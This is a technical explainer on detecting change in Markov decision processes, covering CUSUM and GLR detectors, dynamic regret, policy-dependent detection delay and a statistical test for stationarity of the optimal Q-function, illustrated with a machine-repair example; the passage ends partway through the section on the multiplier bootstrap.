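# Detecting change in Markov decision processes: tests of stationarity, sequential detectors and their use in policy learning

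## Decision processes that change, and how a change is detected

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Most of its theory assumes that the rules of the agent's environment stay the same, so that an action that worked last month works equally well today. Outside games, this assumption often fails. Demand for a product shifts, motors wear, and people tire of messages. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, describes a study of American medical interns whose phones prompted them to move about more. An intern who has had many prompts may start to ignore or resent them, and a prompt that once helped can then do harm.

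Change detection is an older subject, with roots in factory quality control. It studies how to tell quickly, from noisy measurements, that the process behind them has changed. In reinforcement learning, its methods can be used to check the assumption that the rules are fixed and to signal when a learner should discard what it has learned. They are harder to apply there because an agent sees only the results of its own actions, while a factory inspector can measure whatever comes off the line.

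### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the process is in some state s. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward with expected value r(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that r and P depend on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

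An example of a Markov decision process is a machine with two states, working and broken. In the working state the only action is to run the machine, which earns a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1. In the broken state the agent can either patch the machine, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.5, or call a technician, who costs 0.5 and always succeeds. A failed patch leaves the machine broken for another step.

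To compare the two repairs the agent has to weigh a cost now against earnings later. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward k steps ahead the weight γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of a reward today. The optimal Q-function, Q(s, a), is then the expected total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

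Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. In each state, an optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q. For the machine, the equation has three unknowns, and the table gives its solution for two success rates of the patch.

| State and action | Q if a patch succeeds half the time | Q if a patch succeeds 80% of the time |
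|---|---|---|
| Working, run | 8.76 | 9.01 |
| Broken, patch | 7.27 | 7.91 |
| Broken, call technician | 7.39 | 7.61 |

At a success rate of 0.5 the agent should always call the technician, and at 0.8 it should always patch. This change in a single transition probability changes every entry of the Q-function, including the value of running a machine that still behaves as before.

In practice the agent does not know P and r. Model-based algorithms estimate them from data and then solve the equation. Model-free algorithms, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimate Q directly from observed rewards and next states. Much of the theory uses an episodic version of the model, in which the process restarts every H steps and the agent adds up the rewards within each episode without discounting.

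### How a process changes, and what the change costs

In a changing environment, the transition and reward functions have a time index, P_t and r_t. (Stationarity of these functions is distinct from stationarity of the Q-function or the optimal policy.) In a piecewise-stationary MDP, they stay fixed except at a finite number of change points, where at least one of them changes abruptly. Under gradual drift, both may change slightly at every step, and theorists bound the total change instead of the number of changes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) uses the common definition of such a variation budget. The budget for transitions is the largest change in the transition probabilities over all states and actions between each pair of consecutive episodes, summed over all pairs. The budget for rewards is defined the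 same way.

The two descriptions measure different things. Suppose the patch's success rate jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 in one step. The probability of a repaired machine rises by 0.3 and that of a broken one falls by 0.3, so the budget used is 0.6 and there is one change point. If the rate rises by 0.001 a step for 300 steps, the budget used is still 0.6, but there are 300 change points, each too small to detect on its own. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) note in *DARLING* that neither setting contains the other, so a lower bound on regret for drifting processes does not carry over to piecewise-stationary ones.

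The usual yardstick for an agent in a changing environment is dynamic regret. For episodes t = 1, …, T it is

Regret = Σ_t [ V_t^opt(s_1) − V_t^agent(s_1) ]

where V_t^opt(s_1) is the expected reward of the best policy for episode t from its starting state, and V_t^agent(s_1) is the expected reward of the policy the agent actually used. The comparison is with a decision maker that switches to the right policy at the moment of each change. This is a severe standard. The milder alternative, comparison with the best single policy in hindsight, suits changing environments badly, as Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, point out, since every fixed policy may perform poorly. In the machine example, always calling the technician earns 0.864 a step in the long run. Once patches succeed 80% of the time, always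 patching earns 0.889. An agent that never notices the improvement loses 0.025 a step for ever, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Avoiding that linear growth is the minimum that theorists ask of an adaptive method.

An agent can adapt to change by forgetting old observations. A sliding window keeps only the most recent W observations, and exponential discounting gives an observation of age t the weight η^t, with η slightly below 1. Domingues and colleagues treat both as cases of a kernel weight, which shrinks with an observation's age and with its distance from the state and action of interest, so the agent can pool data from similar states as well as from recent times. The agent can also restart on a schedule, erasing what it has learned at set intervals, or it can run a change detector beside an ordinary learning algorithm (the base learner) and restart only when the detector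 raises an alarm.

Windows and schedules each have a number that must be chosen. A window of 100 patches estimates a success rate of one half with a standard error of 0.05, but after a change it mixes old results with new ones until 100 new patches have come in. The right length depends on how often changes come, which the agent seldom knows. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, give this as the main reason for using alarms, since a detector can be prior-free, meaning it needs no advance knowledge of how often or how much the environment changes. They study the multi-armed bandit, in effect an MDP with a single state, where each action (an "arm") has its own reward distribution.

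There is some direct evidence that restarting on an alarm works better than restarting on a schedule. Nonaka and colleagues started from RestartQ-UCB, a Q-learning algorithm that restarts at intervals computed from the variation budget and resets every Q-value to its theoretical maximum. They replaced the schedule with a rule based on reward. The agent compares what it would earn over the remaining time at its current rate with what it would earn if it lost some reward while relearning and then returned to its best past level. It restarts if the second figure is larger. With this rule and gentler resets, dynamic regret fell by 74% in one simulated environment and by 91% in another. Both results are empirical, and the rule assumes that the agent knows how much time is left.

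Restarting after each change discards data that would be useful if old conditions return. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, studied how to track a mean that switches S times among M values over T observations. A learner that knows the change points but starts from scratch after each one accumulates error of order √(ST). If it also recognises each returning value and pools all past data on it, the order falls to √(MT). With 100 changes among four values, the second error is a fifth of the first. But pooled data can be mislabelled, and Gafni and colleagues found that beyond a certain point more reuse makes the estimates worse, because the bias from mislabelled data grows faster than the noise averages out.

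### Testing a data set and monitoring a stream

Change detection takes two forms. In the first, all the data are collected before the analysis begins. The analyst starts from the hypothesis that nothing changed, computes a statistic that tends to be large if something did, and reports a change if the statistic exceeds a critical value. The type-I error is the probability of reporting a change when there was none, and by convention analysts often set it at 5%. The power is the probability of reporting a change that did occur. The test of Li and colleagues on recorded health data has this form.

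In the second form, observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the detector either raises an alarm or continues. Repeating a 5% test at every step would produce too many false alarms, since over 100 independent batches with no change, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. Designers of sequential detectors therefore control false alarms over time. They use measures such as the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes, whose reciprocal is the false-alarm rate, and the probability of any false alarm within a fixed horizon. The counterpart of power is the detection delay, the time between the change and the alarm.

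Lowering a detector's threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but makes false alarms more likely. *Beyond boundaries (2024)*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a detector built for speed alone as "trigger-happy". Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example in which the mean of normally distributed observations with standard deviation 1 shifts from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. On one simulated sequence, a threshold of 2 produced an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been crossed sooner after the change, but the detector would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

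### The CUSUM recursion

The detector in that example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Before Page, inspectors used Walter Shewhart's control chart, which compares each new measurement with fixed limits and ignores the earlier ones. The chart works for large faults but is slow to detect small ones. Page's procedure adds up weak evidence across measurements until there is enough to signal a change.

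Suppose the observations x_1, x_2, … follow a known distribution f0 before the change and a known distribution f1 after it. The evidence in a single observation is the log-likelihood ratio, log f1(x)/f0(x), which is positive when x is more probable under f1. The CUSUM statistic starts at W_0 = 0 and follows the recursion

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log f1(x_n)/f0(x_n))

with an alarm the first time W_n reaches a threshold b. Before the change the average increment is negative, so the statistic keeps falling back to zero. After the change the average increment is positive and the statistic climbs. Its average rate of climb is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f0 to f1, written D(f1‖f0), a standard measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told from data from the other.

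The floor at zero prevents the sum from falling far below zero during a long period without a change, which would leave a deficit that evidence after the change would first have to cancel. It also makes W_n equal to the largest total of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting points up to n, so the procedure uses the most likely change point at every step without searching for it.

If the patch's success rate moves from 0.5 to 0.8, each success adds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 to the statistic, and each failure adds log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. Two successes raise the statistic from 0 to 0.940. A failure then lowers it to 0.024, and another failure would make it negative, so it returns to 0. The average increment is 0.5 × 0.470 − 0.5 × 0.916 = −0.22 before the change and 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.19 after it.

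Xie and colleagues set the threshold at b = |log α|, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the user will accept. One false alarm per 1,000 observations gives b = log 1,000 = 6.9. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) uses Wald's identity to calculate the delay. Under this identity, the expected value of a random sum when it stops equals the average increment times the expected number of terms. A sum that climbs by 0.19 on average and stops at 6.9 therefore needs about 6.9/0.19, or 36, observations. The figure is approximate because the calculation ignores the floor at zero and the small overshoot at the end. Individual runs also vary a good deal, and fifteen successes in a row would be enough to set off the alarm.

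Lorden proved that, as α shrinks, every procedure that keeps to the false-alarm rate has a worst-case average delay of at least about |log α|/D(f1‖f0), and that CUSUM attains this bound. George Moustakides later proved CUSUM exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, which is the average delay for the worst change point and the worst history before it. Because the delay grows with the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold, or 12 observations to the delay.

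### When the distributions are unknown

CUSUM needs both f0 and f1. An agent that is still learning its environment has neither. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) detector fills the gap with estimates. For every possible split of the data so far, it compares the best fit of one distribution to everything with the best fit of two distributions, one on each side of the split, and it keeps the split that gives the largest improvement. For outcomes that are successes or failures, the version in Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, is

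GLR_n = max_k [ k · kl(m_{1:k}, m_{1:n}) + (n − k) · kl(m_{k+1:n}, m_{1:n}) ]

Here m_{1:k} is the average of the first k outcomes, m_{k+1:n} is the average of the rest, and m_{1:n} is the overall average. The divergence between success rates x and y is kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)). If the averages before and after the split at k agree, both terms are near zero.

For normally distributed data with variance σ², the bracket simplifies to [k(n − k)/n] × (difference of the two averages)² / (2σ²). This form is also safe for successes and failures if σ² is set to 1/4, the largest variance they can have. If the success probability shifts from 0.5 to 0.8 and the split is at the true change point, its average is then about 0.18 × k(n − k)/n.

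The price of ignorance shows up in the threshold, which now has to allow for a search over every split at every time. Huang and colleagues use

β(n, δ) = 6 log(1 + log n) + (5/2) log(4n^{3/2}/δ) + 11

which keeps the probability of a false alarm over the whole horizon below δ. With δ = 0.001, the patch example then calls for about 800 observations before the change and 800 after it. Gafni and colleagues use an equivalent statistic, a scaled difference of averages, with a smaller threshold, and that brings the requirement down to roughly 310 on each side. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the 36 of CUSUM, since a cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a stricter demand than a cap on their rate. Still, the same statistic with two proven thresholds gives answers that differ by a factor of more than two, so a good part of the gap must come from the proofs and not from the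 problem. A practitioner can look for a lower threshold by simulation, though Xie and colleagues call that route onerous.

The formula also shows that the detector needs observations from before the change as much as from after it. If the agent has patched only 100 times when the change comes, the average value 0.18 × k(n − k)/n can never exceed 18, however long the agent goes on patching, and both thresholds are higher than that. With so few earlier observations, the detector's estimate of the pre-change behaviour is too imprecise. Huang and colleagues therefore state their guarantees in terms of a pre-change window, which is the minimum number of observations before the change, and a latency, which is the time within which the detector raises the alarm with a chosen high probability. For a good detector, the sum of the two grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

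A missed change can make the next one harder to detect. Suppose the success rate goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5, and the detector misses the first change. Its record now mixes data from both rates, with an average of perhaps 0.65, so the second change looks like a shift of 0.15 instead of 0.3. Because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, the second change takes about four times as many observations to detect. Gafni and colleagues call this confounding. Many regret guarantees avoid the issue by assuming that changes are large enough and far enough apart for the detector to catch each one. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points (2026)* drops this assumption to measure the harm from missed changes. The GLR detector is also slower to compute, because its statistic generally has no recursion like that of CUSUM, and the work per step grows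 with the length of the record unless the user limits how far back it searches.

### The policy decides what evidence arrives

So far the delay has been counted in patches rather than time steps. If observations arrive at a fixed interval, the expected delay in time is that interval multiplied by the expected number of observations. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection (2012)* uses this relation for sensors that watch several regions. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between patching and calling whenever the machine is broken. After the change the machine is broken one step in ten, so the agent patches about once in 20 steps, and 36 patches take about 720 steps. The delay in steps is 20 times the number of patches, even though the statistic, the threshold and the change in the machine are the same as before.

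The detection delay depends on the policy. Many learning algorithms usually take the action that currently looks best and otherwise take a random one. If the agent acts at random in one decision out of ten, it patches once in about 218 steps, and the delay rises to about 7,800 steps. If it follows the policy that was optimal before the change, it always calls the technician and never patches, so the detector never raises an alarm.

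Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. Under the current policy, the old and new environments produce the same distribution of observations, so no statistical method can detect the change from the data. Their examples are physical, such as a robot joint that weakens during a job that does not use it. Changes range continuously from dormant to fully visible. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, measure this visibility with an information number, the average log-likelihood ratio per time step after the change. The detection delay is inversely proportional to this number, which depends on the policy. For the coin-tossing agent, the number is 0.19/20, or a little under 0.01.

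A change is easier to detect in an action the agent uses than in one it has given up. Suppose patches succeed 80% of the time, so the agent sensibly patches the machine at every breakdown, and the success rate then falls to 50%. The agent still patches once every six steps on average, and a CUSUM with the same threshold detects the change in about 190 steps. An improvement in an action the agent has given up, however, stays dormant. Competent learners make this worse. Huang and colleagues point out that good bandit algorithms try inferior actions only about log T times in T steps. A detector that needs log T observations of such an action would have to wait for a time of order T, by which point the regret is linear. The remedy is forced exploration, which means deliberately trying neglected actions, but this reduces reward.

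How much reward an agent should give up to explore depends on when the change comes, which nobody knows in advance. Before the change, the coin-tossing agent earns 0.011 less per step than one that always calls the technician. Suppose both run for 10,000 steps, the change comes halfway, and the coin-tosser switches to patching as soon as its alarm sounds. Leaving false alarms aside, its regret is about 53 units of reward before the change and 10 during the detection delay, compared with 126 for the agent that always calls the technician. If the change comes later than about step 6,700, the agent that always calls has the smaller regret.

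## Five meanings of stationarity

When the success rate of a patch rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model of the machine, its optimal Q-function and its optimal policy all change. Some other changes alter the transition probabilities but none of the optimal values, and some alter the optimal values but not the best action in any state. Anyone testing for stationarity must therefore first decide what should be constant. Li and colleagues (*Annals of Statistics*, 2025) distinguish five assumptions, each applying from some time T_0 onwards.

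| What is stationary | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The model | The transition probabilities P_t and the expected rewards r_t |
| The Q-functions of all stationary policies | For every policy π that uses one rule throughout, the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards |
| The optimal Q-function | The expected discounted reward of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards |
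| The optimal policy | The best action in each state |
| The behaviour policy | The rule by which actions were chosen while the data were collected |

### How the assumptions are related

Li and colleagues proved that each of the first four meanings implies the next if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the rewards are bounded. A stationary model implies stationary Q-functions for all stationary policies. These imply a stationary optimal Q-function, which implies a stationary optimal policy. The fifth meaning, a stationary behaviour policy, is not part of this sequence.

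Two of the links are almost immediate. If the model never changes, the expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't change either. And if the optimal Q-function never changes, the action with the largest Q-value stays the same, given a fixed rule for breaking ties.

The middle link is harder to prove. The optimal Q-function is the maximum over all policies, but the assumption covers only policies that use one rule throughout. In a changing process the best policy generally changes over time, as *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) points out. The proof therefore has to show that no time-varying policy does better than the best policy that uses one rule throughout.

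It does so with policy iteration, a standard method of improving a policy in steps. The method starts from any stationary policy. By assumption, this policy's Q-function is the same at all times, so the policy that picks the action with the largest Q in each state is also stationary. The new policy is at least as good as the old one, and by assumption its Q-function is constant over time too. Repeating the step gives a nondecreasing sequence of Q-functions, which converges to a time-independent limit because rewards are bounded. By the Bellman equation, the largest gap between this limit and the optimal Q-function at time t is at most γ times the gap at time t + 1, and therefore at most γ^K times the gap at time t + K. Since this holds for every K and the gaps are bounded, the gap at time t is zero.

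The last step needs a discount factor below 1. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous states, which Li and colleagues assume in the theory for the test they later built. This gap matters little, because with bounded, discounted rewards a stationary model gives a stationary optimal Q-function for continuous states too.

### Why the implications do not run backwards

In a simple example, a van drives from a depot to one of two sites, A or B, and returns, taking one step each way. Driving out earns nothing, and the only action at each site earns 1. The road leads to A before the change and to B afterwards. This changes the model, but each state has only one action, so there is only one policy, and it earns the same as before.

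We now add a second action at site B, idling, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 4.74 at the depot and 5.26 at either site, both before and after the change, so the optimal Q-function is still constant over time. But a policy that idles at B has a value at the depot of 4.74 long before the change, when the van never reaches B, and 0 afterwards. The optimal Q-function can thus be stationary even when the Q-functions of worse policies are not.

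Researchers who design simplified models for planning have studied the same gap. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that a model can be wrong about part of the state and still give every policy under consideration its correct value, if that part doesn't affect those values. The choice of policies matters. For example, the paper includes two models that give the same values for every deterministic policy but different values for random ones.

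A simple case of this has one state and two actions. The first action pays 1 and ends the process. The second pays nothing, and it leaves the agent in the same state before the change but ends the process after it. Always taking the first action is worth 1 in both periods, and always taking the second is worth 0. The value of choosing by coin toss falls from 0.91 to 0.5 after the change, because the agent no longer gets another try when it takes the second action. The optimal Q-function also changes, since the value of taking the second action once and then acting optimally drops from 0.9 to 0.

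The optimal policy is less sensitive to change than the optimal Q-function. Doubling every reward doubles the optimal Q-function but doesn't change the ranking of the actions. In a more ordinary example, the patch's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The Q-value of patching rises from 7.27 to 7.33, but calling the technician is still better, at 7.39.

Whether the optimal Q-function is stationary can also depend on the discount factor. If an action that used to give an immediate reward of 0.9 now gives a reward of 1 one step later, its value stays at 0.9 when γ = 0.9 but rises to 0.95 when γ = 0.95.

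### When the behaviour policy changes

Suppose that for a year the machine's operator tosses a coin to choose between patching and calling, and then always calls. The share of steps on which the machine is broken falls from 11.8% to 9.1%, and the average reward rises from 0.853 to 0.864. The chance that a broken machine is working again one step later rises from 75% to 100%. An analyst who looks only at states and rewards would conclude that repairs have become more reliable.

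A patch still succeeds half the time, and the technician still always succeeds. The probabilities that define the decision problem are conditional on the action, and the operator changed only how often each action occurs, so the optimal policy is the same. Conversely, the machine may change even if the operator follows the same rule throughout. Some detectors report a change in the environment when only the operator's behaviour has changed.

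### Choosing what to test

Li and colleagues test the optimal Q-function for stationarity. They rule out the behaviour policy because they consider it irrelevant to how to act. Testing the Q-functions of all stationary policies would mean going through the policies one by one, and with two actions and 20 states there are already more than a million deterministic policies.

Li and colleagues object to testing the model because the next state may have many components. In the study of medical interns, the state has four variables, one of which is a lagged copy of another. Even a Gaussian model of the next state would need three means and six variances and covariances, each a function of the current state and action. Choosing the wrong form for any of these functions could create a false sign of change or hide a real change. The Q-function has only one value for each state and action. They concede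 that it is also hard to estimate, because a few rarely visited state-action pairs can make the estimates for other pairs less accurate.

These are reasons of convenience, and other statisticians have made the opposite choice. Wang, Shi and Wu (2023) test the model directly in *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making*, though two of them also co-wrote the paper on the Q-function. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides existing tests the same way, into model-free and model-based.

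Another argument starts from the learner's purpose. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) holds that models should be distinguished only by their results on the policies and functions to which they will be applied. For a learner that wants the optimal policy, a change that leaves the optimal Q-function intact makes no difference. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) recounts the related result that if a model gives every deterministic policy its correct value, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real process.

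Ignoring such a change even helps, because the learner can keep its old data. Fitted Q-iteration, a common way to estimate the optimal Q-function from records, starts from a guess and improves it by repeated regression. Each regression predicts the observed reward plus the discounted best value of the next state under the current guess. If the model changed partway through the record, the regression averages this quantity over the two periods, weighting each period by how often the state-action pair occurs in it. Li and colleagues show that this averaging is harmless when the optimal Q-function is the same before and after the change. That function satisfies the Bellman equation of both models, so it satisfies any weighted average of the two. In the van example, A follows the depot in some records and B in others, but both sites are worth 5.26.

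The argument has a practical gap because it concerns the true Q-function, and a learner has only an estimate. The van never visited B before the road changed, so the learner has no data on what to do there. The van may idle for some time after the change, and a test that correctly reports a stationary optimal Q-function gives no warning. The theory of Li and colleagues excludes this case by requiring, in effect, that the data cover all states and actions well at every time. Their choice of the optimal Q-function also does not suit an analyst evaluating a fixed, suboptimal policy, such as a hospital's current schedule of messages, because the value of that policy can fall sharply while the optimal Q-function stays the same.

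The opposite error is to react when the Q-function has changed but the optimal policy has not. Suppose all payments double, including the technician's fee, and the agent restarts. If it chooses between the two repairs by coin toss for 1,000 steps while it relearns, it loses about 21 units of reward and returns to the policy it already had, which is to call the technician. Li and colleagues justify their test partly as a way to assess the optimal policy. A constant optimal Q-function does guarantee a constant optimal policy, but a rejection does not show that the policy has changed.

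Reacting to a change of scale is not always wasteful, though, because pooling data from before and after the change can rank the actions wrongly. Suppose the operator only patched before the payments doubled and only called afterwards, and that 70% of the records of the running machine are from before. The pooled estimates are then 1.3 for the reward for running and 1 for the technician's fee. These estimates make patching look better, at 9.14 against 9.05, although calling was better throughout. If the operator had followed the same rule in both periods, the average rewards would all have grown in proportion and the ranking would have been right. So a change in the behaviour policy, which is harmless when the optimal Q-function is constant, can lead to the wrong choice of action when the Q-function changes.

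Li and colleagues reject testing the optimal policy directly, though it seems a way to avoid needless restarts. The optimal policy depends on the data in a highly nonlinear way, which makes the error of its estimate hard to describe, and there may be more than one optimal policy. In the machine example, the two repairs are equally good at a success rate of about 0.596, so a rise from 0.59 to 0.60 changes the optimal policy. Yet an agent that keeps calling the technician falls short of the new optimum by only about 0.01 at a breakdown. A test of the policy would have to detect this minor change, while rightly ignoring much larger changes in value that leave the optimal policy the same.

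### Two definitions of the Q-function at time t

"The optimal Q-function at time t" has two meanings when the model changes. One takes the model of time t and computes the Q-function as if that model would last for ever. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call this frozen model a snapshot. The other definition looks forward, and counts the rewards that the process will actually pay, including those after later changes. It satisfies a Bellman equation with time indices:

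Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P_t(s′ | s, a) · max_{a′} Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)

Li and colleagues use the forward-looking definition. The two definitions can give very different values, for example in a process with one state and one action, where the reward is 1 per step until the change and 0 afterwards, and γ = 0.9.

| Time | Snapshot Q | Forward-looking Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps before the change | 10 | 9.9 |
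| 20 steps before | 10 | 8.8 |
| 10 steps before | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 step before | 10 | 1 |
| After the change | 0 | 0 |

The snapshot value drops from 10 to 0 at the change. The forward-looking value declines for dozens of steps beforehand, then drops only from 1 to 0 at the change.

The choice of definition does not matter for the hypothesis that nothing changes. If one function satisfies the Bellman equation of every snapshot, it also satisfies the equation with time indices, and vice versa. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two Q-functions are constant in exactly the same cases. This equivalence holds only if the hypothesis covers the whole future. If the reward stops ten steps after the record ends, the forward-looking Q-function already varies within the record, and no test could detect this from the data.

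The definitions differ on what a change looks like. To study the power of their test, Li and colleagues assume an optimal Q-function that is constant up to a change point, jumps, and is constant again. Under the snapshot definition, any single abrupt change in the model that affects the optimal Q-function produces this pattern. Under the forward-looking definition, few such changes do. If the model is fixed before the change, the Q-function can stay constant up to the change only if the change leaves the expected best value of the next state as it was. The rise in the patch's success rate from 0.5 to 0.55 meets this condition, because calling remains optimal and the values of the two states do not change, but the stopped reward does not meet it. Li and colleagues say their test also detects more general changes, and they support this with simulations that include gradual ones.

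The estimates follow the snapshot definition. Fitted Q-iteration uses one Q-function for all time steps, and the data from before the change contain only rewards of 1, so it converges to 10 regardless of the coming change. Estimates from before and after the change point therefore show an abrupt drop, even though the decline is gradual under the forward-looking definition.

The forward-looking definition can also give a policy that no learner could find. Suppose the plant will close, after which the machine will earn nothing. The optimal agent stops calling the technician two steps before the closure, because a call would no longer earn back the fee. An agent without advance information about the closure has no reason to stop. Lecarpentier and Rachelson give their planner the current snapshot but not the future, and it plans for the worst evolution allowed by a limit on the rate of change.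 Li and colleagues use the forward-looking definition, but they aim for the policy that does best until the model next changes, which is closer to the snapshot definition.

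## A test of the optimal Q-function on recorded data

Li and colleagues designed their test of the optimal Q-function for data that have already been collected. The data give the state, action and reward of each of N subjects, such as the medical interns, at every time from T_0 to T. If one optimal Q-function holds throughout, estimates from the data before and after any time u should differ only by noise. The analyst compares the two estimates at every candidate time u, keeps the largest difference, and works out how large it would usually be if nothing had changed.

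### Two estimates for every candidate time

For each u, the analyst runs fitted Q-iteration twice, once on the data from T_0 to u and once on the data from u to T. With a handful of states, each run produces a table of Q-values. Step counts and mood scores are continuous, however, so Li and colleagues write the Q-function as a weighted sum of L fixed basis functions of the state:

Q(a, s) ≈ β_{a,1} Φ_1(s) + … + β_{a,L} Φ_L(s)

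Each action has its own L weights. The basis functions can be waves of different frequencies or smooth bumps spread over the state space (splines). Each round of fitted Q-iteration is then an ordinary least-squares regression for the weights. Statisticians call this the sieve method when L grows with the amount of data.

The number of basis functions, L, must be large enough for the sum to approximate the true Q-function well, but small enough to keep the weights from becoming noisy. The approximation error shrinks at the rate L^{−p/d}, where d is the number of state variables and p is the smoothness of the rewards and transitions (roughly, how many derivatives they have). With p = 2, halving this error takes 1.4 times as many basis functions for one state variable and four times as many for four. Li and colleagues choose L by cross-validation, fitting the Q-function on four fifths of the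 subjects and checking how closely it satisfies the Bellman equation on the rest.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Let D_u(a, s) be the absolute difference between the two estimates at action a and state s. Li and colleagues propose three statistics:

TS_1 = max_u w_u · (average of D_u over all recorded state-action pairs)

TS_∞ = max_u w_u · max_{a,s} D_u(a, s)

TS_n = max_u w_u · max_{a,s} D_u(a, s) / σ̂_u(a, s)

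Here σ̂_u(a, s) is the estimated standard error of the difference, and the weight is

w_u = √( (u − T_0)(T − u) / (T − T_0)² )

The weight is 0.5 for a split in the middle of the record and 0.3 for a split one tenth of the way through. If the variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the length of its segment, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/(u − T_0) + 1/(T − u). Multiplying by w_u gives the difference the same standard deviation at every u. Without the weight, the largest difference would usually come from a short segment, whether or not anything had changed. The GLR detector for normal data contains the square of this weight.

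The Q-estimate from a very short segment may be far off or may not exist. Li and colleagues therefore skip all splits within a fraction ε of either end, with ε = 0.1 in their simulations.

The three statistics respond to different changes. Suppose the Q-value of one state-action pair jumps by 10, no other value moves, and the pair makes up 1% of the record. The largest change is 10, but the average change is only 0.1, so the average statistic may miss it. The plain maximum may come from a rarely visited pair with a noisy estimate instead of from the pair that changed. Dividing by the standard error corrects for this, but the standard error is also estimated, which adds noise. Li and colleagues expected the normalised statistic to have both more power and a higher type-I error than the other two.

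### A worked example

Suppose that each day an app either sends a prompt or sends no prompt. There is only one state, and γ = 0.5. One user's record runs from day 0 to day 7, so T_0 = 0 and T = 8.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | prompt | silent | prompt | silent | prompt | silent | prompt | silent |
| Reward | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

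With one state and two actions, fitted Q-iteration gives the action with the higher average reward a Q-value of that average divided by 1 − γ. The other action's Q-value is its own average reward plus γ times the first action's Q-value.

For the split at u = 4, the average reward for prompting is 2 before the split and 0 after it, while the average for silence is 1 throughout. Before the split, prompting is better, with a Q-value of 2/0.5 = 4, and silence has a Q-value of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. After the split, silence is better, with a Q-value of 2, and prompting has a Q-value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The Q-value of prompting falls by 3. The Q-value of silence falls by 1, although its average reward doesn't change, because the days that follow are worth less. Each action makes up half of the record, so the average difference is 2. With a weight of 0.5, the split contributes 1.00 to the average statistic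 and 1.50 to the maximum.

| Split u | Change for prompt | Change for silence | Weight | Weighted average | Weighted maximum | Weighted normalised maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.433 | 1.08 | 1.52 | undefined |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.484 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.28 |

The row for u = 2 shows why the test excludes splits near the ends. The estimate before this split depends on one prompt and one silent day, and the high reward on day 0 makes the difference larger than at u = 4, even after weighting. The normalised statistic is undefined at u = 2 because the estimated standard error for silence is zero. With ε = 0.25, the candidates are 3, 4 and 5, and the three statistics are 1.00, 1.50 and 1.90, all from the split at u = 4.

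### The multiplier bootstrap

To decide whether 1.00 is large, the analyst needs the distribution of the statistic when nothing has changed. Standard tables don't include this distribution because the statistic is a maximum over many correlated splits, and often over many states as well. Li and colleagues simulate the distribution with a multiplier bootstrap, which relies on an approximate formula for the error of the Q-estimate.

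The formula uses temporal-difference errors. For subject i at time t, with S′ as the next state, this error is

δ_{i,t} = R_{i,t} + γ max_a Q(a, S′) − Q(A_{i,t}, S_{i,t})

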